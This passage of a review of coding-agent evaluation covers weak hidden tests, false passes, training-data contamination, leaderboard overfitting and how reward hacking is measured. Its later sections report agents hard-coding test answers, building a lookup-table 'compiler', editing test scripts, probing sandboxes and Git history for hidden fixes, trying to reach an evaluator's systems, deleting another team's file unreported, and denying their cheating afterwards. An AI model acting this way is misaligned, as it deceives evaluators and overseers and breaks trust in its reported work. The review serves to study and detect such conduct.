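Mutants may not resemble the mistakes that agents make, so La and colleagues also looked at 1,210 real submissions. Of the 493 that passed all the simpler tests, 209 (42%) failed at least one test in a full game session. The best agent scored 46.4% on the benchmark, and pass rates would have been 12.7 to 20.9 percentage points higher without the full-session tests. Two game developers reviewed 195 submissions against the task descriptions and, after settling three disagreements, upheld every verdict.

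### Were "solved" SWE-bench tasks really solved?

SWE-bench and its successors mostly take their tests from the original pull requests. The developers wrote those tests to check their own changes and had no reason to anticipate the different mistakes an agent might make. Attacks on SplitBench exposed 34 tasks whose original tests were too weak, but ordinary incorrect submissions also pass weak tests.

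In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write additional tests for two subsets of SWE-bench. They ran these tests on the reference solution and the agents' passing patches, and reviewed any difference in results by hand. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, asks for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test has missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately, then stopped with an error if the lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

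The study found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. It also found 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes across the two subsets, although some had passed only because the harness misread the test logs. In one log, the harness mistook a comment for a test name. On SWE-bench Verified, the corrections turned the top agent's 0.8-point lead into a tie.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark ran only the test files that the original developers had changed. When they ran all the projects' test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. The benchmark's regression suite had been too small to catch what these patches broke.

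Wang, Pradel and Liu then had a model write tests to distinguish each passing patch from the reference solution, and it succeeded for 29.6% of them. A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. For the remaining 51, the bug report didn't say enough to decide which behaviour was right. One wrong patch was for a SymPy bug in which the library rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The patch turned off the check in the affected mode, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong.

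Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) later found a higher figure in *SWE-ABS*. They had a model create faulty solutions that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

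This method can itself produce tests that don't match the task, because a new test may enforce a detail of the reference solution that nobody requested. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked for this by hand and had to correct the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django task asks the agent to change how the framework passes a database password to another program. The original test uses only text passwords, and 25 patches failed a new test that uses other types, such as numbers. Yu, Cao and colleagues treat these failures as bugs, but by their summary the task never mentions such passwords, so the new test could also be enforcing an unstated requirement. The 51 undecided patches in the earlier study suggest that cases like this are common. Both studies are good evidence that false passes occur often, but the exact rate depends on how one judges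 behaviour that the task leaves open.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A patch that behaves correctly may still not be good enough to use. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project, which hidden tests usually don't check.

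In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge into the project. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

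METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) reports a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and weren't told who had written each submission.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the agents' test-passing pull requests would still not be merged, and the models' scores were on average about 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic grader.

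Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so they were false passes. Maintainers rejected others for their style or quality, which is weak evidence about whether the tests were accurate. For those patches, the mistake would be to assume that a pass meant the project would accept the code.

METR also looked for false failures by asking maintainers to review patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. False failures may be less common on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-Bench Pro because annotators had screened Verified for overly strict tests, but 27 tasks is a small sample.

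The agents had one attempt and no feedback from the maintainers, whereas human developers can usually revise their work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for current agents.

### Checking tests that outsiders can't read

Hiding the tests prevents agents from tailoring their code to pass them, but it also makes faulty tests harder to find. A developer who sees only that an agent failed a task can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the tests required something the task didn't state.

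The researchers who audited SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and CooperBench could find these faults because the tests were hidden only from the agents. Fully private tests are less likely to end up in training data, a problem that contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders then have to trust the benchmark's owner to find the faults.

An owner can at least investigate failures. Dan and colleagues ran four agent configurations on every task and had a model judge whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This revealed problems in 39 tasks that an earlier comparison of the instructions, tests and reference solutions had missed. Tasks that no strong agent can solve are a sensible place to start. GameEngineBench has 43 of these, and their pass rates alone can't show whether they are hard or broken. The expert review makes it more likely that they are hard,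 but it covered only 39 of the 110 tasks.

Investigating failures won't reveal false passes, but the benchmark's owner can look for them with mutation testing and publish the number of surviving mutants without publishing the tests.

Outsiders could also check for both kinds of error without reading the tests. An engineer could write a solution from the instruction alone and submit it, along with several deliberately broken versions. If the grader rejected the good solution or accepted a broken one, the owner would know which task to examine. Each result would reveal a little about the tests, as it did for the students who kept resubmitting their programs, so the owner would have to limit submissions.

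## Can answers leak before the run begins?

A closed network and a fresh container control what an agent can reach during a run, but they don't affect what the model learned in training. If the training data included a published fix, the model may be able to reproduce it even in a sealed container.

Scores can leak information too. Developers who keep whichever version of an agent scores best are fitting it to the hidden tests, even if nobody sees them.

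### What should a benchmark discount?

Suppose a task reports a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. A model might pass because it remembers the change that fixed this bug. It might not have seen the fix but know Django well enough to go straight to the right file. Or it might know nothing about Django and find the fault by reading the code and testing ideas.

A benchmark should discount memory of a particular fix, because that memory won't help with the next bug. Most readers want the score to measure general skill. Knowledge of the repository is harder to classify, since it helps a company that builds on Django but not one whose code is private. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 popular Python projects, so its scores probably overstate how well agents handle unfamiliar code, even when the model remembers none of the fixes.

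It is hard to tell from a patch whether a model remembered the fix or worked it out. *Benchmark Contamination* describes how Anthropic had a Claude model compare patches with the reference solution and estimate the probability that each was memorised. Copied code and distinctive comments counted as evidence, but overlap that any competent programmer would produce did not. This method can miss memorisation when a model remembers the idea of a fix but writes the code differently.

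### What OpenAI's probes recovered

Faulty tasks were one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of those audited had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

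The other reason was contamination, which OpenAI first noticed when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score, although some of the passes may have been good guesses.

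To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the description, the reference solution and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. It could change the prompts or supply the opening words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

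All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's ID and a fragment of its description, which said that something shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right class and method and wrote the exact new condition, including a check for a missing password that the fragment didn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named a file and method in the astronomy library Astropy, then quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word.
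- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a Django task. It reproduced details of the description and the exact fix, down to the line numbers.

These examples show more than one kind of memory. The Astropy fix deleted the lines that Opus 4.5 quoted, so the model could have learned them from an older copy of the library without seeing the fix. Gemini's answer is hard to explain unless the model had seen the task or the pull request behind it.

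OpenAI published examples but no count for each model. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for a different set of models. Human experts revealed each task description a piece at a time and checked the model's replies for details it had not yet received. Every model recalled part of the patch or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

OpenAI found fewer and weaker signs of contamination when it probed SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. It therefore recommended the benchmark, but stopped doing so after discovering how many of the tasks were broken.

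### Finding the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam had raised the same suspicion a year earlier in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, with no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. The best model, o3, was right on 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best result they reported on popular projects outside SWE-bench was 53%.

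Some bug reports mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also looked only at reports without file paths or import statements. On these, o3 scored 70% on Verified, 50% on newer issues from the same projects and 47% on other popular projects. Most of the drop is between old and new issues in the same projects, which suggests memory of particular tasks more than knowledge of the projects. But projects move their files, so a model's knowledge of the layout may be out of date for newer issues.

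The researchers also ran two tests for remembered code. In the first, they deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked the models to write them again. On Verified, up to 34.9% of the five-token sequences in a model's answer matched the reference solution, compared with at most 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. In the second, they showed a model only the lines before a fix and asked it to continue. Depending on the model, it reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks. This result is weaker evidence because the test has no comparison group, and a passage may be a single line that many programmers would write the same way.

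### How much does familiarity add to a score?

None of these probes measures how many passes a model would lose without its memory. Chen and colleagues came closer by disguising the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the descriptions, shuffled the order of definitions and rewrote code near the fix without changing what it did. They also renamed each project's own files and functions. `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. The model with the largest fall attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination.

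Renaming had the largest effect, and by itself it lowered three of the models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. However, even a programmer who has never seen Django would find `LedgerSuite` less informative than `QuerySet`. To test whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, but with so few solved tasks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

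The number of actions is better evidence. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on Verified but only 8% more on the new issues, so it had apparently relied much more on familiar names in the old tasks. But the fall in pass rate reflects the loss of both memory of the fixes and knowledge of the projects, and a model that recognizes a task despite the disguise may keep some of both.

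Liu, Liu and colleagues looked for contamination in the public results in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026). They reasoned that contamination would make older tasks easier to solve, but they found no detectable relationship between a task's age and how many of the top ten agents solved it. This is weak evidence against contamination, because every task had been public since 2023 or earlier and the models behind the leading entries could have seen all of them.

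### Tasks the model hasn't seen

The obvious remedy is to write new tasks, though some are newer than others. Of the 80 coding tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, 34 come from real commits, and the builders reworded the requests so that a web search for the text won't lead to the original. They acknowledge that a model may still have seen the commit. Rewording probably does little to stop a model from recalling a solution, since it lowered pass rates by at most two points in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The other 46 tasks have no upstream code, and 22 of these use invented projects. An invented project can't be in the training data, but it may lack the history and oddities of real software.

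New tasks can also leak after release. WorkBuddy Bench publishes its tests and solutions, so later models may train on them. Its builders plan to release new versions and can include a canary string, a unique marker that helps people detect whether a training set contains the benchmark. A canary prevents exposure only if model developers search for it and remove the files that contain it.

OpenAI now prefers tasks that experts write privately, although outsiders can't check whether these tasks favour the owner's agent. Testing a hosted model also sends the instructions and much of the code to the company that runs it. The hidden tests can stay with the evaluator, but the tasks remain private only if that company doesn't train on what it receives.

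*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a benchmark that continually collects fresh issues from GitHub. A model can still have seen the projects in training, even if the issues are new. The sets are also small. On 110 issues, GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.27%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 25%. When the tasks change, a higher score may only reflect easier tasks.

A benchmark builder can instead keep a published task and write new test inputs. Code that returns remembered values, which produced some of the false passes on SplitBench, will then fail. A remembered fix will still pass, because a correct fix works on any input.

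ProgramBench asks agents to rebuild a program from its behaviour, but its tasks include well-known software such as SQLite, whose source code is public. To discourage agents from recalling that code, Yang and colleagues tried requiring a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. The experiment can't show how much recall contributed, because a model can translate code it remembers, and the rule also led more agents to use Python, which may have suited them better. The programs' length suggests that agents didn't usually copy the originals outright. Among submissions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 in the originals.

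### How scores leak information

Even secret, newly written tasks can leak through their scores. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains this using machine-learning competitions. Once a team changes its model in response to a score on held-out data, the model is no longer independent of that data. The team's score may then keep rising while the model's real performance stays the same.

Choosing the best of several equally good systems is enough to cause this. Suppose a developer has several versions of an agent, and each would solve 70% of an unlimited supply of similar tasks. On a benchmark with n tasks, chance will put some versions above 70% and others below. If their scores vary independently, the best one will average about:

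0.7 + c × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

Here c depends on the number of versions and is 1.16 for 5, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

| Versions tried | Average best score, 100 tasks (%) | Average best score, 500 tasks (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 20 | 78.6 | 73.8 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 75.1 |

On new tasks, the winning version would fall back to about 70%.

Real versions of an agent tend to solve the same tasks, so the gain from choosing the best one is smaller. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified all solved 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so their results differed on only 164. If results varied at random on those 164 tasks alone, choosing the best of 20 versions would add about 2.3 points, compared with the 2.8 points between first and eighth place.

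### Limiting what a score reveals

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger of reusing held-out data. The labels were random, so no method could truly predict more than 50% of them. A simulated analyst started with 10,000 variables, kept those that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training data and the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into a model. The model appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the same held-out data.

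The reusable holdout gives the analyst access to the held-out data only through an algorithm. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and the algorithm compares it with the held-out result. If the two are close, the algorithm only confirms the match. If they differ by more than a threshold, it releases the held-out result with random noise added, so the analyst learns very little about the held-out data from each answer. The algorithm can report only a limited number of mismatches before the analyst needs new data, and this limit grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples.

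*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a similar idea to leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of two points, a team at 70% that submits a version scoring 71% will see 70% again, but a version scoring 74% will show as 74%. The team can't build on small, lucky gains because it never sees them.

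After k submissions on n examples, the Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's grows with √k. For 100 submissions and 500 tasks, the Ladder's formula gives about 0.21, or 21 percentage points before multiplying by a constant. That guarantee is still too loose to distinguish coding agents a few points apart, although the actual error may be much smaller.

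Both methods also need an organiser who controls all access to the held-out data. Anyone can download the tests for SWE-bench Verified, run them as often as they like and publish only the best result. Even on a private benchmark, publishing results for each task helps outsiders check a score but also gives developers much more to fit their agents to.

### Evidence from coding benchmarks

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The study found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that the rules let some companies publish only their best result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

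In coding, the clearest evidence comes from systems that repeatedly modify a program and keep changes that raise its score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) compares four such systems on programming-contest problems, using public tests during the search and the contest's private tests afterwards. Only 9 of 30 runs improved on both. The other 21 are not all cases of overfitting, because some had unchanged results on the private tests. On one problem, though, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. Overfitting is probably easier in these systems, which improve one program for one problem, than when tuning an agent across hundreds of tasks.

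The evidence from SWE-bench is only circumstantial. Liu and colleagues found three entries that combined the scaffold EPAM AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The scaffold had probably changed between entries, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference would carry over to new tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that modify themselves. If the same tasks guide the changes and provide the final score, the score can rise even if the agent gets no better at other tasks.

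The *SWE-rebench* team runs every model with the same scaffold and prompts, which removes one opportunity for tuning. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, uses one part of the test data for the public leaderboard and a separate part for the final ranking. A coding benchmark could similarly publish scores on half of its tasks and run each agent once on the other half. If agents' scores rose more on the public half than on the other half over the years, that would be much stronger evidence of overfitting than any of these studies provides.

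## Do hidden-test results show whether an agent is willing to cheat?

Hidden tests measure whether an agent's code works, and their results alone don't establish whether the agent is honest. Some people nevertheless treat code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones as proof of cheating, or conclude from a long run of clean passes that an agent doesn't cheat.

### When code passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones

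*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the two results to measure reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended work. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole program. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature each. The hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as:

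gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, so a program that fully meets it has a gap of zero. Zhao and colleagues infer that a positive gap means the agent gamed the visible tests. But an agent can also fall short of a specification by making mistakes, and four of their own examples show how different the causes can be:

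| Program | Visible tests passed (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) | Gap (points) | Main cause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| C compiler chosen by the search | 97 | 0 | 97 | Memorised answers |
| Earlier C compiler from the same search | 53 | 43 | 10 | Unfinished work |
| Database | 100 | 35 | 65 | Features that don't work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8 | 83.3 | 14.5 | Invalid programs accepted |

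The first program is plainly a cheat. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and its own "compiler" only looked up the answers. The same search had already produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. Codex wrote the cheat, but the people who set up the search had chosen to keep whichever version did best on the visible tests, so the search software dropped the genuine compiler in favour of the table.

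The database is a different case. The agent wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues agree that this wasn't deliberate, despite the 65-point gap.

A program can score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones even when nobody has gamed the visible tests. The clearest example is Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers tested it against a different suite, and nobody had tuned it to SpecBench's visible tests. It still scores lower on the hidden tests, mainly because it accepts faulty programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The true gap may be larger, because about half of the hidden tests came from the suite its developers had used.

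Large gaps were common across the benchmark. Claude Code's averaged between 43 and 48 points, depending on the search method. But when Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits. Many more programs mishandled unusual inputs or had features that didn't work together.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th-percentile gap (the level that only a tenth of runs exceed) rose by about 27 percentage points. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation. The trend could arise without any cheating, because a larger program has many more ways for its parts to conflict.

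Two other results suggest that the gap mostly measures ability. Weaker models had larger gaps, although they did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests. And when the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, presumably because the agent could now see what was wrong. But the same change widened the gap on the C compiler task by 25 points.

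A gap of zero isn't reassuring either. Some of the compilers had no gap because they didn't work at all and failed both suites. Correct code can also produce a gap when a hidden test is wrong, as in the faulty benchmarks described earlier.

### Reading the code as well as the results

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared hidden tests with other ways of detecting cheating in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder with the test cases and the testing script, both of which the agents could edit. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. They also checked for edited test files and had language models judge the final code. People then reviewed the flagged solutions.

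Three agents attempted the 145 problems whose tests were sound. Of the 435 submissions, nine passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test:

- Two had answers to test cases written into the code.
- Three used a rule that worked for many inputs but didn't solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues call this undesirable but not clear reward hacking.
- Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

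So only two of the nine were clear cheats. The hidden tests also missed three of the five clear cheats that the reviewers confirmed on these problems. In two of them, Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded some of the answers but still failed visible tests, so there was no gap between visible and hidden results. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the testing script but submitted a correct solution.

The language-model judges did better. GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution on the sound problems and missed none of the known cases of cheating. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added very little to such a judge. However, nobody reviewed most of the solutions that every detector cleared, so any cheating that they all missed in those solutions would not appear in the figures.

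The result may not carry over to larger programs. A judge can read a whole contest solution, but it would probably struggle with an operating system. The hidden cases in EvilGenie were also a random sample from the same set as the visible ones, so they missed many of the same errors. SpecBench's hidden tests are better at exposing bad code, but they don't show why it is bad.

Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) set a more demanding standard in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, an audit of 3,810 passing runs from five agent benchmarks. They label a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't do the intended work. Their judges call it a violation only if they also find evidence of a specific exploit or misrepresentation, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

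In one run, for example, an agent wrote all seven tests that a task requested but put them in a new file instead of the existing one. The grader should have failed it, but nothing suggested that the agent was trying to deceive anyone. These judgements are hard even with full transcripts. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31. A gap between visible and hidden test results is much weaker evidence than a transcript, and by itself it meets none of the three conditions.

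### Why clean passes don't show restraint

An agent succeeds with a shortcut only if it thinks of the shortcut, tries it and finds that it works. The probability is therefore:

P(successful shortcut) = P(thinks of it) × P(tries it, having thought of it) × P(it works, once tried)

The middle term is the agent's propensity, or willingness to cheat. If the benchmark is built so that the agent can't reach a shortcut, the last term is zero, and so is the product, whatever the propensity. Even a thousand clean passes would then provide no evidence about the agent's propensity.

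This argument applies only to shortcuts that the environment blocks. If submitted code could still forge a test report and an agent never does so, that is some evidence that the agent is unwilling to cheat, but it may only mean that the agent didn't think of it.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gives direct evidence of what a sealed environment can conceal. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, each made three attempts at 20 difficult tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui closed the network and removed all later commits, so the published fixes were nowhere in the environment. The agents could read the code but not change it.

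Nearly every model searched for them anyway. Some tried to download the fix or looked for later commits with ordinary Git commands. Others searched Git's internal storage for deleted commits. Some also searched the rest of the disk for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the code, or probed the limits of the sandbox. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model made what Gui counts as an attempt. The searches usually began after honest work had stalled, and more models tended to make attempts on harder tasks.

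In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash had to fix a video decoder and recalled that FFmpeg had published a fix. It tried to download the corrected code, checked whether the connection was really down, and looked for later commits in the repository. When all of this failed, it worked out a fix from the code. A grader that sees only the final answer can't distinguish this run from one in which the agent never looked for the published fix.

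Gui's results record whether a model made an attempt in any of its three runs, so they don't give a rate per run. Some of the actions are ambiguous. One task was to repair a broken build, and Gui accepts that an engineer would normally inspect the installed packages to do that. Some of the searches on other tasks may have been equally innocent. The study didn't include any GPT models, and the models it did include varied a lot. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui flagged MiniMax M3.1 Flash on nine and Kimi K2.7 Code only on the broken build.

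Opus 4.8 also did nothing suspicious outside that task, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem. Jain's review of SWE-Bench Pro transcripts contradicts this, finding that the same model often looked up the published fix. The two studies used different tasks, scaffolds and instructions, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. Still, Opus 4.8's behaviour in Gui's sealed environment was a poor predictor of its behaviour with an open network.

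### Recording failed attempts

A sealed benchmark can provide evidence about an agent's willingness to cheat only if the harness records what the agent tried. A useful log includes blocked connections, commands and the files the agent opened. For example, a pass or fail alone would not have revealed Gemini 3.8 Flash's disguised request to a package server.

An agent's own account isn't good evidence of whether it cheated. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably report this when asked. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. When asked afterwards, the models identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

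In one of these tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage, but it reveals far more about the model's willingness to cheat than its failure to solve an impossible task does.

The reasoning a model writes before acting helps more but is also incomplete. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding from Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark that 72% of exploits came with an explicit written rationale. A monitor that looked only for such a rationale could miss the other 28%. In AISI's tests, some models wrote almost nothing about the step that reviewers later flagged.

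Training may also inadvertently teach models to evade monitors, according to Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the cheating benchmark CheatBench and is quoted in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. This is a good reason to keep the log outside the agent's container.

Evaluators should count the runs that contain an attempt to cheat, not the total number of attempts, because a blocked agent may try five routes in a row, while one that succeeds at once has no reason to try another. A log without attempts is weaker evidence about an agent's willingness to cheat than a log with them, because an agent that discovers early that the network is closed may not try a download it would otherwise have attempted.

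### Leaving a shortcut open on purpose

Evaluators can measure willingness more directly by offering the agent a shortcut and seeing whether it takes it. ImpossibleBench does this with tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. Luo and colleagues explain that no program can satisfy both, so an agent can pass only by exploiting the evaluation. An honest agent should therefore score zero, and no judge is needed to spot cheating.

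Critics doubt that impossible tasks represent ordinary work. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that openly repairing an inconsistent test can be reasonable help. Shetty and Jain (2025) object that impossible tasks test whether models will exploit a bad specification, not how they behave on hard but realistic problems. On their own code-optimisation tasks, models found exploits even when there was no contradiction to prompt them.

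EvilGenie's results support the critics. The benchmark has 145 sound problems and nine whose tests reject some correct answers. Codex hardcoded test answers on four of the nine, but on only one of the 145. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is large enough that a cheating rate on contradictory tasks shouldn't be taken as the rate on normal ones.

Thaman uses solvable tasks with more natural temptations, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from nearby metadata. Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model that was trained differently. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, seems to explain the gap between the two. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

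CheatBench is more recent and covers ten kinds of work. Phan and colleagues give the agent a task that implies it should do the work honestly, then plant a clue that leads to the answer. In one task, the agent has to work out from a photograph where it was taken, and the image's metadata names a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating even if the attempt fails. In the software tasks, the agent has to fix a bug whose reference solution is in the Git history.

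These are the rates for seven of the nine agents, with three of the ten categories:

| Agent | Software engineering (%) | Mathematical research (%) | Menial computation (%) | Overall, ten categories (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 62 | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 92 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 90 | 100 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 95 | 100 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 98 | 100 | 75 |
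| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68 | 52 | 100 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15 | 98 | 100 | 78 |

GPT-6 Sol often cheats in categories other than software engineering, but tests of software engineering alone would suggest that it doesn't cheat. Such tests can also overstate how often a model cheats elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest cheating rate in software engineering but the lowest in mathematical research.

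The security company Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that also measures reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

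### Why the rankings differ

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats often on both CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker. Their results for OpenAI's Astra models differ widely, with 47% for GPT-6 Astra in September and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December. The newer version may behave better, but the two tests also measure different things.

One difference is what they count. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. That is reckless, but it differs from copying an answer, and an agent could be prone to one and not the other. CheatBench's overall figure also includes a score for sycophancy, which measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the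 user's views.

Which opportunities to cheat a benchmark offers matters just as much, as the differences between CheatBench's categories show. Developers may also have trained their newer models to avoid the best-known shortcuts. In Luo and colleagues' audit of the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 68% of the tasks compared and GPT-6 Astra had none. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 73% for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1. Most of the reduction across the audited benchmarks came from fewer look-ups in the Git history, a shortcut that GPT-6 Astra never took in CheatBench.

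Luo and colleagues warn against reading these falls as an improvement in the models' character. They analyzed existing runs, some of which may have had less access to the Git history or the network than others. An agent that stops cheating may also fail the task, which removes its run from a count of passing runs. When they compared Anthropic's models on the 36 tasks that both passed, the rates were 67% and 11%, so this effect explains little of the fall.

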